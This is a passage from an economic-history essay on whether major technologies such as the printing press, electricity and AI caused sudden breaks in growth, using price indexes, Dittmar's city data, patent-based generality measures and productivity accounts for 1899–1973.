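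Correcting for the J-curve moves some growth from the later boom to earlier years, which makes the path smoother and the break less obvious. The correction may not help much with electricity. If David and Wright are right that manufacturers mostly redesigned their factories in the 1920s, unmeasured investment was greatest during the surge and can't explain the slow decades before it.

Crafts has a more specific reason for trusting his late date for steam. He measured the growth of steam power in horsepower, the measure buyers cared about at the time, so his quantity figures don't depend on a price index for engines. From the mid-nineteenth century, the horsepower figures also reflected engines' actual power, not just their nominal rating. Horsepower doesn't capture smoother running or faster journeys, but those gains, like steam's spillovers, came mostly after 1850.

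### Pricing AI

AI services have the same measurement problems in an extreme form, because they improve quickly and many people use them free. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) built a price index for these services. They sorted AI models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and tracked the lowest price in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers pay by the token (a piece of a word). The price per token fell by about 97% a year. But answers got about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a given amount of useful output fell by about 94%.

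By this index, American AI output grew more than twentyfold in both 2024 and 2025, while spending on computing for AI grew by a little over 140% a year. The history of light is a good reason not to read this as a twentyfold gain in welfare, and Korinek and McKelvey warn that higher test scores may not bring equal economic value. On the other hand, a new top tier enters their index only in the month after its introduction. If a model can do something that no earlier model could, the index leaves out that first gain, just as the CPI did with the video recorder.

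Another approach is to ask users what AI is worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026) offered each person in a survey a hypothetical sum, between $1 and $500, to give up all AI chatbots for a month. They estimated the average sum users would need, then multiplied it by twelve and by the number of American users to get an annual total for the United States.

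| | Average per user per month | Users (millions) | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98 | 98.8 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115.3 | $172 billion |

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by two of the same economists of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in revenue for the main AI companies. Slides by Collis show that this estimate also used a value of $98 a month per user, so the rise to $116 billion reflects only an increase in users. In the latest update, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, with a slightly lower value per user than in March.

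A minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of these totals. In March 2026 the median user said they would give up chatbots for about $11 a month, while 12% said they would refuse even $500. Nobody had to act on their answer, and people tend to ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. Almost half of the users also had chatbots for work, so part of the value they reported may already be counted in GDP through their employers' output.

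Even at face value, $172 billion is about 0.55% of American GDP. Spread over the time since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it comes to less than 0.2 percentage points of uncounted growth a year. That is quick for a new technology, but well under half of the growth that Aghion and colleagues found missing in an ordinary year, most of which came from restaurants, hotels and shops.

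## Was the printing press a sudden break?

Economists have found no trace of the printing press in estimates of national income, although many historians call it one of the most revolutionary inventions ever. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, in western Germany, around 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in about 200 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by about two-thirds. Printing clearly changed the book trade within a lifetime. Historians and economists disagree more about how new Gutenberg's idea was and how much it changed the rest of the economy.

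### What Gutenberg combined

Gutenberg's method used reusable metal letters that a printer could arrange into a page, an oily ink that stuck to metal, a screw press, and paper. The press and paper were already familiar. Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) traces paper from China, where people used it by the second century AD, through the Muslim world to Europe. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) reports that paper mills spread into Germany between 1390 and 1450, just before printing began.

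Printing was much older in East Asia. The Chinese were printing books by the ninth century, usually from blocks of wood, each carved with a whole page. Later, printers in China and Korea used movable type made of wood, ceramic and metal. Nobody has shown that Gutenberg knew of this work. Whether East Asian printing counts as a "clear precedent" under Mokyr's definition of a macroinvention depends on whether the inventor had to know about it.

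Gutenberg's main contribution seems to have been a way to make good type in large quantities. The metal had to be hard and keep its shape as it cooled, which required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony that early printers kept secret. In Usher's terms, printing was a cumulative synthesis of one difficult new element and several old ones.

Even that element may have taken longer to develop than historians once thought. In the standard method, a craftsman carves a letter on the end of a steel punch and hammers it into softer metal to make a hollow called a matrix. The matrix goes into a mould, and every letter cast from it comes out the same. Around 2000 Paul Needham, an expert on early books, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a programmer, used a computer to compare images of the letter "i" in Gutenberg's first type and found hundreds of different shapes. According to Agata and Agata's *Analysis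 of the Gutenberg 42-line Bible types aided by type-image recognition*, the two concluded that Gutenberg either used many matrices at once or used temporary ones he had to remake between castings.

If the matrices were temporary, the standard method came later, and other printers may have helped to invent it. Agata and Agata looked for similar variation in about 120,000 letters from 46 pages of Gutenberg's Bible. The small strokes that marked abbreviations varied too much in position to have come from a single matrix for each letter. But they found less variation on the earliest pages, which may mean Gutenberg's workshop added matrices during the printing. Adding matrices would be consistent with permanent matrices as well as temporary ones, so the evidence is stronger against one matrix per letter than against the standard method as a whole.

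### Faster output and cheaper books

By March 1455, according to Quillette, buyers had taken every available copy of Gutenberg's Bible. Printing reached more than 120 cities by 1480. Dittmar counts 205 by 1500, only 11% of the 1,811 cities in the comparison but including 60 of Europe's 100 largest. Printing spread quickly for such an expensive business. A printer who could not make type had to pay four to ten years of a craftsman's wages for a full set of equipment.

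*Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimates European book production from the sixth to the eighteenth century. Our World in Data quotes its finding that Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced there in the fourteenth century.

The research group AI Impacts used their figures to test whether this was a break from the earlier trend. Its *Historic trends in book production* reports that the doubling time of output fell from 104 years before printing to 43 years afterwards, so growth rose from about 0.7% a year to 1.6%. Output in the century up to 1500 was also about 180 years ahead of the old trend. However, the same method finds jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before Gutenberg. The manuscript estimates rely on many corrections for lost books, and there is only one figure per century,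 so they can't show how abrupt any of these jumps was.

Prices are better evidence of a quick change. Dutch and English records both suggest that the real price of books fell by about two-thirds or more within eighty years of Gutenberg's invention, and much more slowly after that. The price before printing is uncertain, because the English series has only 32 prices from before 1450. English books may also have become cheaper around 1350, when paper began to replace parchment, in which case printing continued an earlier decline.

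Printing reduced the labour of copying a book far more than it reduced the book's price. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins to print 1,025 copies of a work by Plato, while a scribe charged one florin for a single copy. The charge per copy was therefore 341 times lower, though the press's fee probably didn't include paper. Printers also had to pay for their type and for books they couldn't sell. *Print and the Reformation* (2017) describes early printers producing more copies than the market could absorb.

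### Did cities with presses grow faster?

Dittmar looked for economic effects in cities, because national figures might hide them. There are few records of city incomes from this period, so Dittmar used population instead, reasoning that prosperous cities attracted migrants. Deaths outnumbered births in most cities of the time, so these cities could grow only if enough people moved there.

Printing could have attracted people to a city by making its merchants more skilled. The first known printed mathematics book, published in Treviso in 1478, taught commercial arithmetic to young people who wanted to go into trade. Hundreds of similar manuals followed, covering interest, exchange rates and bookkeeping. They were cheapest and easiest to find in the cities that printed them, because books were heavy and easily ruined by damp. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as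 much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

The table shows how much more population grew between 1500 and 1600 in cities that had a press by 1500 than in other cities. The figures are converted from Dittmar's logarithms.

| Comparison | Extra growth, 1500–1600 |
|---|---|
| Simple averages | 22% |
| Allowing for size, location, universities and other differences | 21% |
| 202 cities with complete records | 40% |
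| Ports among those 202 | 300% |
| Other cities among those 202 | 11% (not statistically significant) |
| Using distance from Mainz | 78% |

Cities that later got presses had not grown significantly faster than others between 1400 and 1500, which suggests that printers did not simply pick cities that were already growing quickly. On the second estimate in the table, printing accounts for 18% of all European city growth in the sixteenth century. This assumes that cities with presses did not take migrants from cities without them. Dittmar offers some evidence for this, but it is a strong assumption because so much city growth came from migration.

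The result for ports is harder to accept. Dittmar argues that commercial skills were worth more where transport was cheap, but a fourfold difference in population is too large to credit to printing alone, and the other 67 cities with presses show no clear advantage. Only 16 of the ports had early presses, so a few that prospered for other reasons, such as the expansion of overseas trade in the same century, could have a large effect on the result, even though Dittmar allows for the general advantage of Atlantic ports.

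### How far to trust distance from Mainz

Printers chose where to work, so cities with presses may have differed from other cities in unrecorded ways. Dittmar tried to address this by using distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affected whether a city got a press but had no other effect on its growth. At first only a few people in Mainz knew how to cast type, and most early printers elsewhere had trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press, whether or not they were good places for business.

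In Dittmar's data, a city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 4 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, and grew about 2% less over the next century. If distance affected growth only through printing, dividing the second effect by the first gives the effect of a press on growth. Dittmar estimates this effect at 78%, but the margin of error runs from almost nothing to a tripling of the population.

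The instrument works only if cities near Mainz had no other reason to grow. Dittmar checked whether they were already growing faster between 1400 and 1500, and found no statistically significant relationship between distance from Mainz and growth. This is weak reassurance, because the pre-printing estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero and was larger than the estimate for the period after printing (−0.05 against −0.03). An earlier version of the study, which compared cities only within the same country, found the opposite pattern before printing, also without statistical significance. The data are too poor to show whether cities near Mainz were already growing faster before Gutenberg.

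Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, argues that distance is an unreliable instrument in general. Places near each other tend to be alike, so distance from almost any town can appear to explain an outcome that varies by location. Zhao simulated outcomes that depended entirely on distance from one random point, and found that distance from a different random point seemed to matter in 94% of the trials. The simulations exaggerate the problem, because they contain no random variation apart from location and each uses 1,000 observations. Dittmar had repeated the analysis with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result.

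Zhao's historical objection is that printing had spread so widely by 1480 that distance from Mainz can't explain why a city still had no press in 1500. Some early printing may not have come from Mainz. Needham and White, in *Beyond Mainz*, find it difficult to connect a large group of early Dutch editions with the city. But distance from Mainz did predict which cities had presses by 1500. Among German-speaking cities, being nearby stopped being an advantage after 1517, as the secret of casting type became public. That fits Dittmar's account, although the change after 1517 could also mean that most suitable cities near Mainz had presses by then.

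The estimate of about 20% is therefore more believable than the 78%, though a few successful ports may account for much of even that. Later researchers tried to avoid the problem of distance. Dittmar (2015), in *New media, competition and growth*, used the early deaths of printing-firm owners as a source of chance changes in competition. Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition*, found that cities grew more where printers produced more material for business education. This supports the idea that commercial knowledge mattered, though growing cities would also have had more customers for business books.

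### Printing and the Reformation

Religious change is the clearest case of printing having a fast effect outside the book trade. Martin Luther published his Ninety-Five Theses against the sale of indulgences in Wittenberg in October 1517. By the end of the year, according to Zhao, printers had published his writings in five cities, including Basel, near the border of the Holy Roman Empire. Between 1518 and 1530, German printers produced about 10 million copies of pamphlets.

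The economist Jared Rubin used distance from Mainz to estimate how much a local press affected whether a city became Protestant. In an early version of the study, cities with a press by 1500 were 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, and the effect was smaller later in the century. This estimate could be flawed in the same ways as Dittmar's, since cities near Mainz may have had other reasons to turn Protestant.

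Zhao's evidence also suggests that a city could get Luther's ideas without its own press. Most of Luther's pamphlets that appeared in several cities came out both near Wittenberg and more than 400 kilometres away within the same year. The average delay was about a month. If ideas moved that fast, comparing cities with and without presses understates printing's overall effect on the Reformation, because people in both kinds of city could read or hear the pamphlets. A local press still helped, since reprinting a popular work was usually cheaper than shipping many copies.

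### Why national income hardly changed

The small size of the book trade explains much of the missing effect on national income. Suppose people spent 0.5% of their income on books after the price had fallen to a third of its old level. Buying the same books at the old price would have cost them another 1% of income, which is the social saving. If buyers would have spent the same total at either price, the true gain is about 0.55% of income. Spread over fifty years, that is about 0.01 percentage points of growth a year, too small to show up in any estimate of sixteenth-century income.

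Such a calculation misses the value of books that nobody could have bought before. Dittmar used software to sort English books by topic and found that almost all were religious in the late 1400s and that variety grew sharply after 1500. Measures of living standards have the same problem with other new goods of the period. Hersh and Voth, in *Sweet Diversity*, argue that Europeans became better off before 1800 as tea, coffee and sugar arrived, even though the usual wage indexes showed stagnation.

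Dittmar's city results are compatible with an almost invisible national effect. The cities with early presses had about 3.2 million people in 1500. If printing made them about 20% larger by 1600, it added roughly 700,000 people, in a continent of tens of millions. Many of these people had moved from elsewhere, so their arrival shows that the cities became more attractive, but not how much more Europe produced. The effect also looks more like a one-off gain than a lasting rise in growth. Allowing for other differences, cities with presses were 21% ahead by 1600 and 35% ahead by 1800, so more than half of the gain came in the first century.

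Printing may also have helped cause some of the damage that hid its benefits. It spread the religious divisions behind the Thirty Years War of 1618–1648, which emptied many German cities and cut the output of German presses by roughly 80%. From 1500 to 1800, German cities with early presses grew more slowly than others in Germany.

### Did readers trust print?

*The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), by the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, makes the best-known case that printing was a revolution. Scribes introduced new mistakes each time they copied a text. Printing put the same text, table or map in front of hundreds of readers, who could compare it with other books and send corrections for the next edition. Eisenstein thought this let knowledge accumulate in a way that manuscripts never had, and helped make modern science possible.

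Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books did not have these qualities. The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass summarises Johns as arguing that these books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts, and that printers often produced small runs for narrow groups of readers. Pirated and careless editions were common. In Johns's account, readers came to trust print only after printers, booksellers and scientific societies had worked for generations to establish which books were reliable.

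Eisenstein and Johns are partly describing different changes. Printing multiplied copies almost at once, and Luther's pamphlets needed little else to spread. Eisenstein's argument about science also requires those copies to be accurate, and their accuracy depended on the habits and rules that Johns describes. If Johns is right about how long these took to develop, printing needed its own complementary investment before scholars could rely on it.

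Craft knowledge was also slow to reach print. Dittmar thinks books probably did little to spread industrial techniques, which usually travelled with skilled workers. Even for printing itself, the first known published instructions for casting type appeared only in 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg began printing in Mainz.

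## Which technologies were general purpose, and can patents show it?

Whether printing was a general purpose technology depends on the definition. It had one basic use, but people in nearly every trade came to rely on printed matter. Bekar and colleagues offer a narrow definition, which requires many different uses across most of the economy, and a broad one, which requires only wide use and which they prefer. Electricity meets both definitions, while printing, railways and the three-masted sailing ship meet only the broad one.

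Such judgements depend on how someone interprets a technology's history. Economists have looked for a more objective test in patents, which record new inventions and the links between them.

### Measuring generality with citations

An American patent cites earlier patents on related inventions, because its owner can't claim anything they already cover. The applicant must disclose the relevant ones, and a patent examiner decides which to cite. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001), in *The NBER Patent Citation Data File*, put these citations into a public database, along with two measures called generality and originality.

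Generality measures how widely the patents that cite an invention are spread across fields:

generality = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

Here sⱼ is the share of the citations that come from field j. Originality applies the same formula to the patents that the invention cites. An "original" patent therefore draws on many fields, but it may still have a clear precedent.

Suppose that an electric motor and a dye each receive ten citations.

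| Field of the citing patents | Motor | Dye |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 4 | 0 |
| Machinery | 3 | 1 |
| Textiles | 2 | 0 |
| Chemicals | 1 | 9 |
| Generality | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The motor's squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Subtracting that from 1 gives a generality of 0.70. The dye's squared shares add up to 0.82, so its generality is 0.18.

The measure is biased against patents with few citations. A patent with only two citations can't score above 0.5, however widely useful it is. Multiplying the score by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations, removes the bias on average. This correction raises the motor's score to 0.78 and the dye's to 0.20. But when a patent has very few citations, the corrected score is mostly noise.

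A more serious problem is that the result depends on where the patent office draws the boundaries between fields. If it split chemicals into three classes, each with three of the nine chemical patents that cite the dye, the dye's uncorrected score would rise from 0.18 to 0.72. The dye would look more general than the motor, even though nobody had found a new use for it.

### A search among 780 patents

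Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, started with about three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999 and studied the 780 that later patents cited most. The most general of these were mainly chemical patents, partly because the American system divides chemistry into many closely related classes. An international classification gave a similar result, so class boundaries may not be the whole explanation.

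Other measures identified different technologies. The fastest-growing patent classes were mostly in computing. Hall and Trajtenberg also expected patents on general purpose technologies to collect citations slowly, because these technologies take a long time to spread, but the patents with long citation delays were mostly in older, slow-moving fields such as packaging.

They therefore looked for patents in the top fifth of the 780 on three measures: the patent's own generality, the generality of the patents that cited it, and the growth of its class over the next five years. Twenty patents met all three criteria, and 18 of them were in information and communication technology, mostly software and internet commerce. The other two covered absorbable surgical stitches and a process for making paper and treating sewage.

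Hall and Trajtenberg's exercise identified computing, as most economists would have expected for the 1980s and 1990s, and they call it a qualified success. But they included growth as a requirement, and the fastest-growing patent classes were mostly in computing anyway. Some of that growth occurred because semiconductor firms had begun to collect patents to defend themselves against lawsuits.

The total of twenty patents is also not evidence that the three traits tend to go together. Hall and Trajtenberg repeated the selection with five versions of the generality measure. If the traits were unrelated, about six patents would pass by chance with each version, and up to about thirty would pass at least one of the five.

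One of the twenty was a 1985 patent that its owners later asserted against companies such as Microsoft and Apple. Its inventor was probably not thinking of internet shopping. Hall and Trajtenberg accept that patents like this may be symptoms of a spreading technology rather than its source.

### Why electricity failed the test

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, applied similar measures to 1920s patents held by publicly traded companies, using citations from patents granted between 1976 and 2002. As Bekar and colleagues report, electrical inventions looked highly novel but had lower generality scores, fewer citations and shorter citation lags than inventions in other fields. Chemical inventions were more general. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general purpose technology.

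Yet by 1976 hardly any business could work without electricity. Part of the explanation is the long gap between the patents and the citations. American patents did not list citations systematically until 1947, and computerised records begin only in the 1970s, so Moser and Nicholas could see only citations made about half a century later. By then electricity was so familiar that inventors patenting electrical appliances had no reason to cite the inventions that had made electric power practical.

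The results also depend on how inventions are classified. One of the most general patents in the sample was for an electric contact. Moser and Nicholas credited it largely to chemistry because its advance was an alloy that resisted heat and sparks, but Bekar and colleagues count it as electrical technology.

The long gap can't explain why chemistry did better, since the gap was just as long for chemical patents. Class boundaries may partly explain it. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia 2017) counts more than 80 chemical classes in the American patent system and only 54 electrical ones, so a citation from one chemical invention to another is more likely to cross a boundary. The chemical inventions of the 1920s may also have been more useful to later inventors. That would be a finding about research rather than use, because a technology can be in use everywhere without appearing in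 many new patents.

Much of what people did with electricity never appeared in patents. A manufacturer who rearranged a factory around electric motors, for example, often had nothing to patent. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) instead uses Swedish industrial statistics and finds that electrification clearly raised energy productivity in industries that used electricity for several purposes. This is evidence that electricity mattered to those industries, but it doesn't measure how general the technology was.

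### Measures that don't need citations

Petralia re-examined electricity using patents from 1860 to 1930, when the technology was spreading. Electrical and electronic inventions rose from about 2% of American patents in 1860 to almost 10% in 1930. Petralia concludes that electricity did meet the criteria for a general purpose technology, and that the spread of electrical invention raised incomes and wages in the counties it reached.

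In *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, Petralia turned this approach into a general method with three measures. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, explain how they work:

- the growth in the number of patents in the technology's own classes;
- the number of classes containing patents that mention the technology in their text;
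- the number of other classes to which the patent office also assigns the technology's patents.

Measures based on what patents mention would count an electric oven among electricity's uses even if its patent cited no electrical invention. This is a clear improvement on waiting fifty years for citations. The measures can still exaggerate the range of uses, because a patent may mention electricity as one of several possible power sources.

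The test is also somewhat circular. Petralia argued in 2017 that if a measure can't identify electricity as general purpose, one should question the criteria or the use of patents. That is reasonable, but it makes electricity's success on the new measures weak evidence that electricity was general purpose. The measures are more informative about technologies whose status is in doubt.

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compare the wording of patents to identify breakthroughs, which are patents unlike earlier ones but similar to later ones. The first condition resembles Mokyr's requirement that a macroinvention have no clear precedent. The second adds influence, which Mokyr's definition leaves out. Neither condition requires a wide range of uses, so an invention that transformed only one industry could score very high without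 being a general purpose technology.

Comparing texts avoids the gaps in early citations but requires a way to decide when two texts are alike. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues found that choosing a language model without first checking it against alternatives can obscure or even reverse a long-run trend.

### Machine learning in job advertisements

Patents record invention better than use, and they appear years after the inventive work. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore used job advertisements, which show what skills firms want. They searched about 202 million American advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019 for 21 emerging technologies, including machine learning, blockchain, 3D printing and quantum computing.

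One study ranked each technology by how evenly its job advertisements were spread across industries, the number and share that were for research jobs, and how evenly those research jobs were spread. Machine learning and several related skills, such as data science and the computer analysis of language, consistently ranked at or near the top. In 2019 this group also ranked above telecommunications, which other researchers had already classed as a general purpose technology.

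The rankings mostly agreed with patent measures based on Petralia's, and helped predict those measures five years ahead. The exception among the four was the ranking by share of research jobs, as technologies with a larger share tended to score lower on patents. Research jobs are also an imperfect sign that a technology is improving. Many scientists use microscopes without making better ones, and the same may be true of many who use machine learning.

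The greatest limitation is that a ranking sets no threshold for being general purpose, so machine learning could come first among 21 technologies even if none of them qualified. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed set of correct answers to check the ranking against. Their data end three years before ChatGPT, so they show that machine learning was spreading widely before generative AI became popular, but not how widely generative AI has spread since.

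### Which patents are AI patents?

Four common methods of identifying AI patents put their share of American patents from 1990 to 2019 at between 3% and 17%. The smallest group, which comes from a keyword search, shows the strongest growth and generality, while the largest, from the US patent office's method, shows the weakest. How much AI looks like a general purpose technology therefore depends partly on how researchers define an AI patent.

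*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) uses a language model trained on patent texts to identify AI inventions. It finds that the two countries have followed similar technical paths and that China has narrowed an early American lead. American AI patents remain concentrated in a few large firms and early centres, while in China they have spread faster across cities and also come from universities and state-owned companies. These results show where AI invention happens but not whether AI is general purpose, since a technology could spread to many cities while remaining useful in only a few industries.

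*The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) separates robots that follow fixed rules from those that use AI to adapt or make decisions. Earlier researchers usually put both in one category. If every robot patent is counted as an AI patent, AI patents will cover many industries that had robots long before they had AI.

### Does economic history need the category?

Better measures would not settle whether "general purpose technology" is a useful category. Alexander Field doubts that steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to be grouped together. Bekar and colleagues quote his objection that an invention with one purpose, such as the cotton gin, can raise productivity a great deal, while one with many uses, such as the felt-tipped pen, may raise it very little.

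David and Wright complain instead that the list of examples "may be getting out of hand". Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw's early list ran from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and included ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production. Rosenberg added chemical engineering. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough to contain so many separate revolutions, and suggest that some entries are parts of larger ones.

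AI raises the same difficulty. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, leave open whether it is a new general purpose technology, an extension of information technology, a part of data science, or not general purpose at all. If it is an extension of information technology, its spread began in the 1950s, which changes any comparison with how long steam or electricity took to spread.

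Bekar and colleagues reply to Field that they never claimed only general purpose technologies matter, so the cotton gin doesn't count against their view. They exclude the felt-tipped pen because it has many close substitutes, and one of their six characteristics of a general purpose technology is that it has none. But this requirement makes it harder to include some examples they want to keep, such as railways. Boats were a good substitute on some routes, so whether railways qualify would depend partly on geography.

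Field also argues that writers have picked the wrong machine, because the steam turbine, not the dynamo, was the critical step towards commercial electric power. Bekar and colleagues reply that a general purpose technology is a changing body of knowledge, with no single critical machine. That is a sensible way to describe electricity, but it leaves no clear starting date for measuring a delay. Electricity looks very slow if the count starts with early experiments, and fast if it starts with cheap power from utilities.

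Bekar and colleagues are less convincing on what patents can prove. They argue that patents can help to show that a technology is general purpose but can't show that it isn't, just as failing to find an angel wouldn't prove that angels don't exist. They are right that Moser and Nicholas's sample was too narrow to rule out electricity as a general purpose technology. But patents can't provide a fair test if only favourable evidence counts. Bekar and colleagues do accept that a technology isn't general purpose if someone can list all its uses and show that each has a substitute, which is possible for a pen but hardly for electricity.

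The best argument for the general purpose category is that a category can be useful without sharp boundaries. Economists distinguish monopolies from competitive industries even though many industries fall in between. The general purpose category likewise draws attention to inventions that need further invention by their users, as electric motors did in factories.

Classing a technology as general purpose is not much help in predicting growth. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general purpose technology because shops, hospitals and astronomers all use them, but lasers fitted into existing ways of working and caused no great disruption. In simulations of a model by Carlaw and Lipsey, the arrival of a new general purpose technology was not consistently linked to faster or slower productivity growth, partly because several such technologies were usually developing at once. The uneven results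 for electricity that Ristuccia and Solomou cite against the theory of general purpose technologies are therefore not evidence against this version of it.

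## Did a cluster of great inventions cause the American productivity surge?

Robert Gordon attributes American growth to a few inventions, whether or not they count as general purpose technologies. RealClearPolicy's *The New Productivity Revolution* (2021) lists them as electrification, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, telecommunications and indoor plumbing, all from the late nineteenth century. Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, argues that a "unique clustering" of such inventions made possible a century of exceptional growth after 1870.

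### One big wave

Gordon's main evidence is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which he calculates after subtracting the contributions of better education and more capital per hour. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer quote the resulting rates in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2017).

| Growth (% a year) | Output per hour | Education and capital | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
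| 1890–1920 | 1.50 | 1.04 | 0.46 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 0.93 | 1.89 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

Education and capital together contributed about one percentage point in each period, so the faster growth of 1920–1970 came from TFP.

*Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth* (Gordon, 2000) describes a wave that began slowly in the late nineteenth century, peaked in 1928–1950 and was over by 1972. Gordon thought the spread of the great inventions was the main cause. He also suggested that limits on immigration and imports had helped by raising wages, much as David and Wright argue for the factories of the 1920s.

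Gordon stresses great inventions, but he thinks their effects came slowly, peaking about half a century after Edison began selling electric power. Some of the benefits also barely appear in GDP. Infant deaths fell from 22% of births in 1890 to less than 1% in the late twentieth century, partly because of clean water and sewers. Gordon cites Crafts's estimate that counting longer lives would triple the growth of real GDP per person in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950.

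### Field's case for the 1930s

A fifty-year average doesn't show when growth was fastest. John Kendrick's 1961 study, which supplied most of the data for this debate, found that TFP grew by 2.0% a year in 1919–1929 and 1.6% in 1929–1937. By these figures, the Depression looks like a setback.

Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, objected to the choice of 1937. Measured productivity usually falls in a slump and recovers in a boom, so growth rates should run from one business peak to another. Unemployment was 14.3% in 1937, compared with 3.2% in 1929, so Field used 1941, when unemployment was 9.9%. On Kendrick's data, TFP outside farming grew by 2.02% a year in 1919–1929, 2.31% in 1929–1941 and 1.29% in 1941–1948.

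The United States was already rearming in 1941, but by the end of that year it had done only 2.5% of its military spending for 1941–1945. According to a Hoover Institution review of Field's later book, the economy of 1941 used about as many workers and as much capital as that of 1929 but produced 33–40% more.

Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, names three main sources of the gains:

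- Manufacturers finished converting their factories to electric power.
- Companies did far more research. They employed 6,274 people in research and development in 1927 and 27,777 in 1940.
- Governments built roads, bridges, airports and dams.

Roads were a complementary investment for cars and trucks. Road building did not keep up with car sales in the 1920s, but between 1929 and 1941 the country's stock of streets and highways grew by about two-thirds, which helped trucking firms, wholesalers and shops.

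The Depression caused only some of the productivity surge. Railway companies could not raise money for new equipment, so they looked for better ways to use what they had, and their TFP grew by 2.9% a year. But Field thinks that advances in chemicals, aviation and electrical machinery would mostly have happened anyway, and that so many industries were advancing at once partly by luck.

### Did the Second World War drive the surge?

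Gordon attributes some of the growth of 1929–1950 to the New Deal, which raised wages and shortened hours, and some to the war. Manufacturers learned by making ships and aircraft in huge numbers, the government paid for new plants, and the number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945.

Field (2025) disagrees about the war. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* estimates that manufacturing TFP rose by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941 and fell by 1.40% a year between 1941 and 1948. Firms had to switch suddenly to goods they had little experience of making. They learned quickly, but most of what they learned applied only to those goods, most of which they stopped making when the war ended.

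The famous wartime successes are compatible with this. Output per hour in airframe production grew by 160% in less than three years, but across all munitions industries it grew by only about 25% between 1939 and 1944. When a factory switched from the B-24 bomber to the larger B-29, its costs jumped and then fell, so tracking either model alone would have shown steady progress. Whether productivity rose overall depends on how many B-24s one B-29 was worth, and no market priced either plane. Field avoids much of this problem by comparing two peacetime years.

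Field's estimate counts the government's wartime plants as an input, and some of them may have been of little use after the war. But leaving them out would only raise the figure from −1.40% to about −0.5% a year. Field also finds that output per hour in manufacturing hardly grew between 1941 and 1948, a result that doesn't depend on how capital is measured. He reports that Gordon is still sceptical. The evidence favours Field on manufacturing, though the war may have done more for other industries.

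### Why the ranking of decades keeps changing

Bakker and colleagues rebuilt the accounts for 1899–1941 using 38 industries. Their largest correction was for education. Kendrick had allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations, but not for rising education within occupations. Among Americans aged 14 to 17, the share enrolled in high school rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938. Attributing part of the growth in output to better-educated workers leaves less of it to count as TFP.

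For the whole private economy in 1929–1941, this correction lowers TFP growth by 0.30 percentage points a year. A measure of capital that gives more weight to short-lived equipment lowers it by another 0.11 points, so the estimate falls from 2.27% a year to 1.86%. The rates after 1948 come from official figures, which use similar methods.

| Rank | Period | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1960–1973 | 2.21 |
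| 2nd | 1948–1960 | 1.98 |
| 3rd | 1929–1941 | 1.86 |
| 4th | 1919–1929 | 1.63 |
| 5th | 2000–2007 | 1.44 |
| 6th | 1989–2000 | 0.97 |
| 7th | 1899–1909 | 0.93 |
| 8th | 1909–1919 | 0.64 |
| 9th | 1973–1989 | 0.48 |

The 1930s now come third, but only 0.35 points behind the leader, and three further assumptions could change the order.

Field later argued that the economy still had slack in 1941, and that TFP would have been 5.6% higher at full employment. Bakker and colleagues reply that unemployment was only about 6% if people in government relief jobs count as employed. Hourly earnings in manufacturing also rose by 10.6% that year, which suggests that employers were already competing for workers.

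Field also adopted a newer output series that updates its price weights every year. It shows faster growth, but such series can drift when prices swing as widely as they did in the 1930s.

Gordon assumes that owners kept old buildings and equipment longer when they could not afford new ones. If so, the capital stock would have been larger than official figures show, and TFP would have grown more slowly. Bakker and colleagues know of no evidence that tests this assumption.

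The next table adds their estimates of each effect to their own figure for 1929–1941. The sums are approximate, because they estimated most of the effects for the economy excluding farming.

| Assumption | TFP growth, 1929–1941 | Rank among the nine periods |
|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues' own | 1.86 | 3rd |
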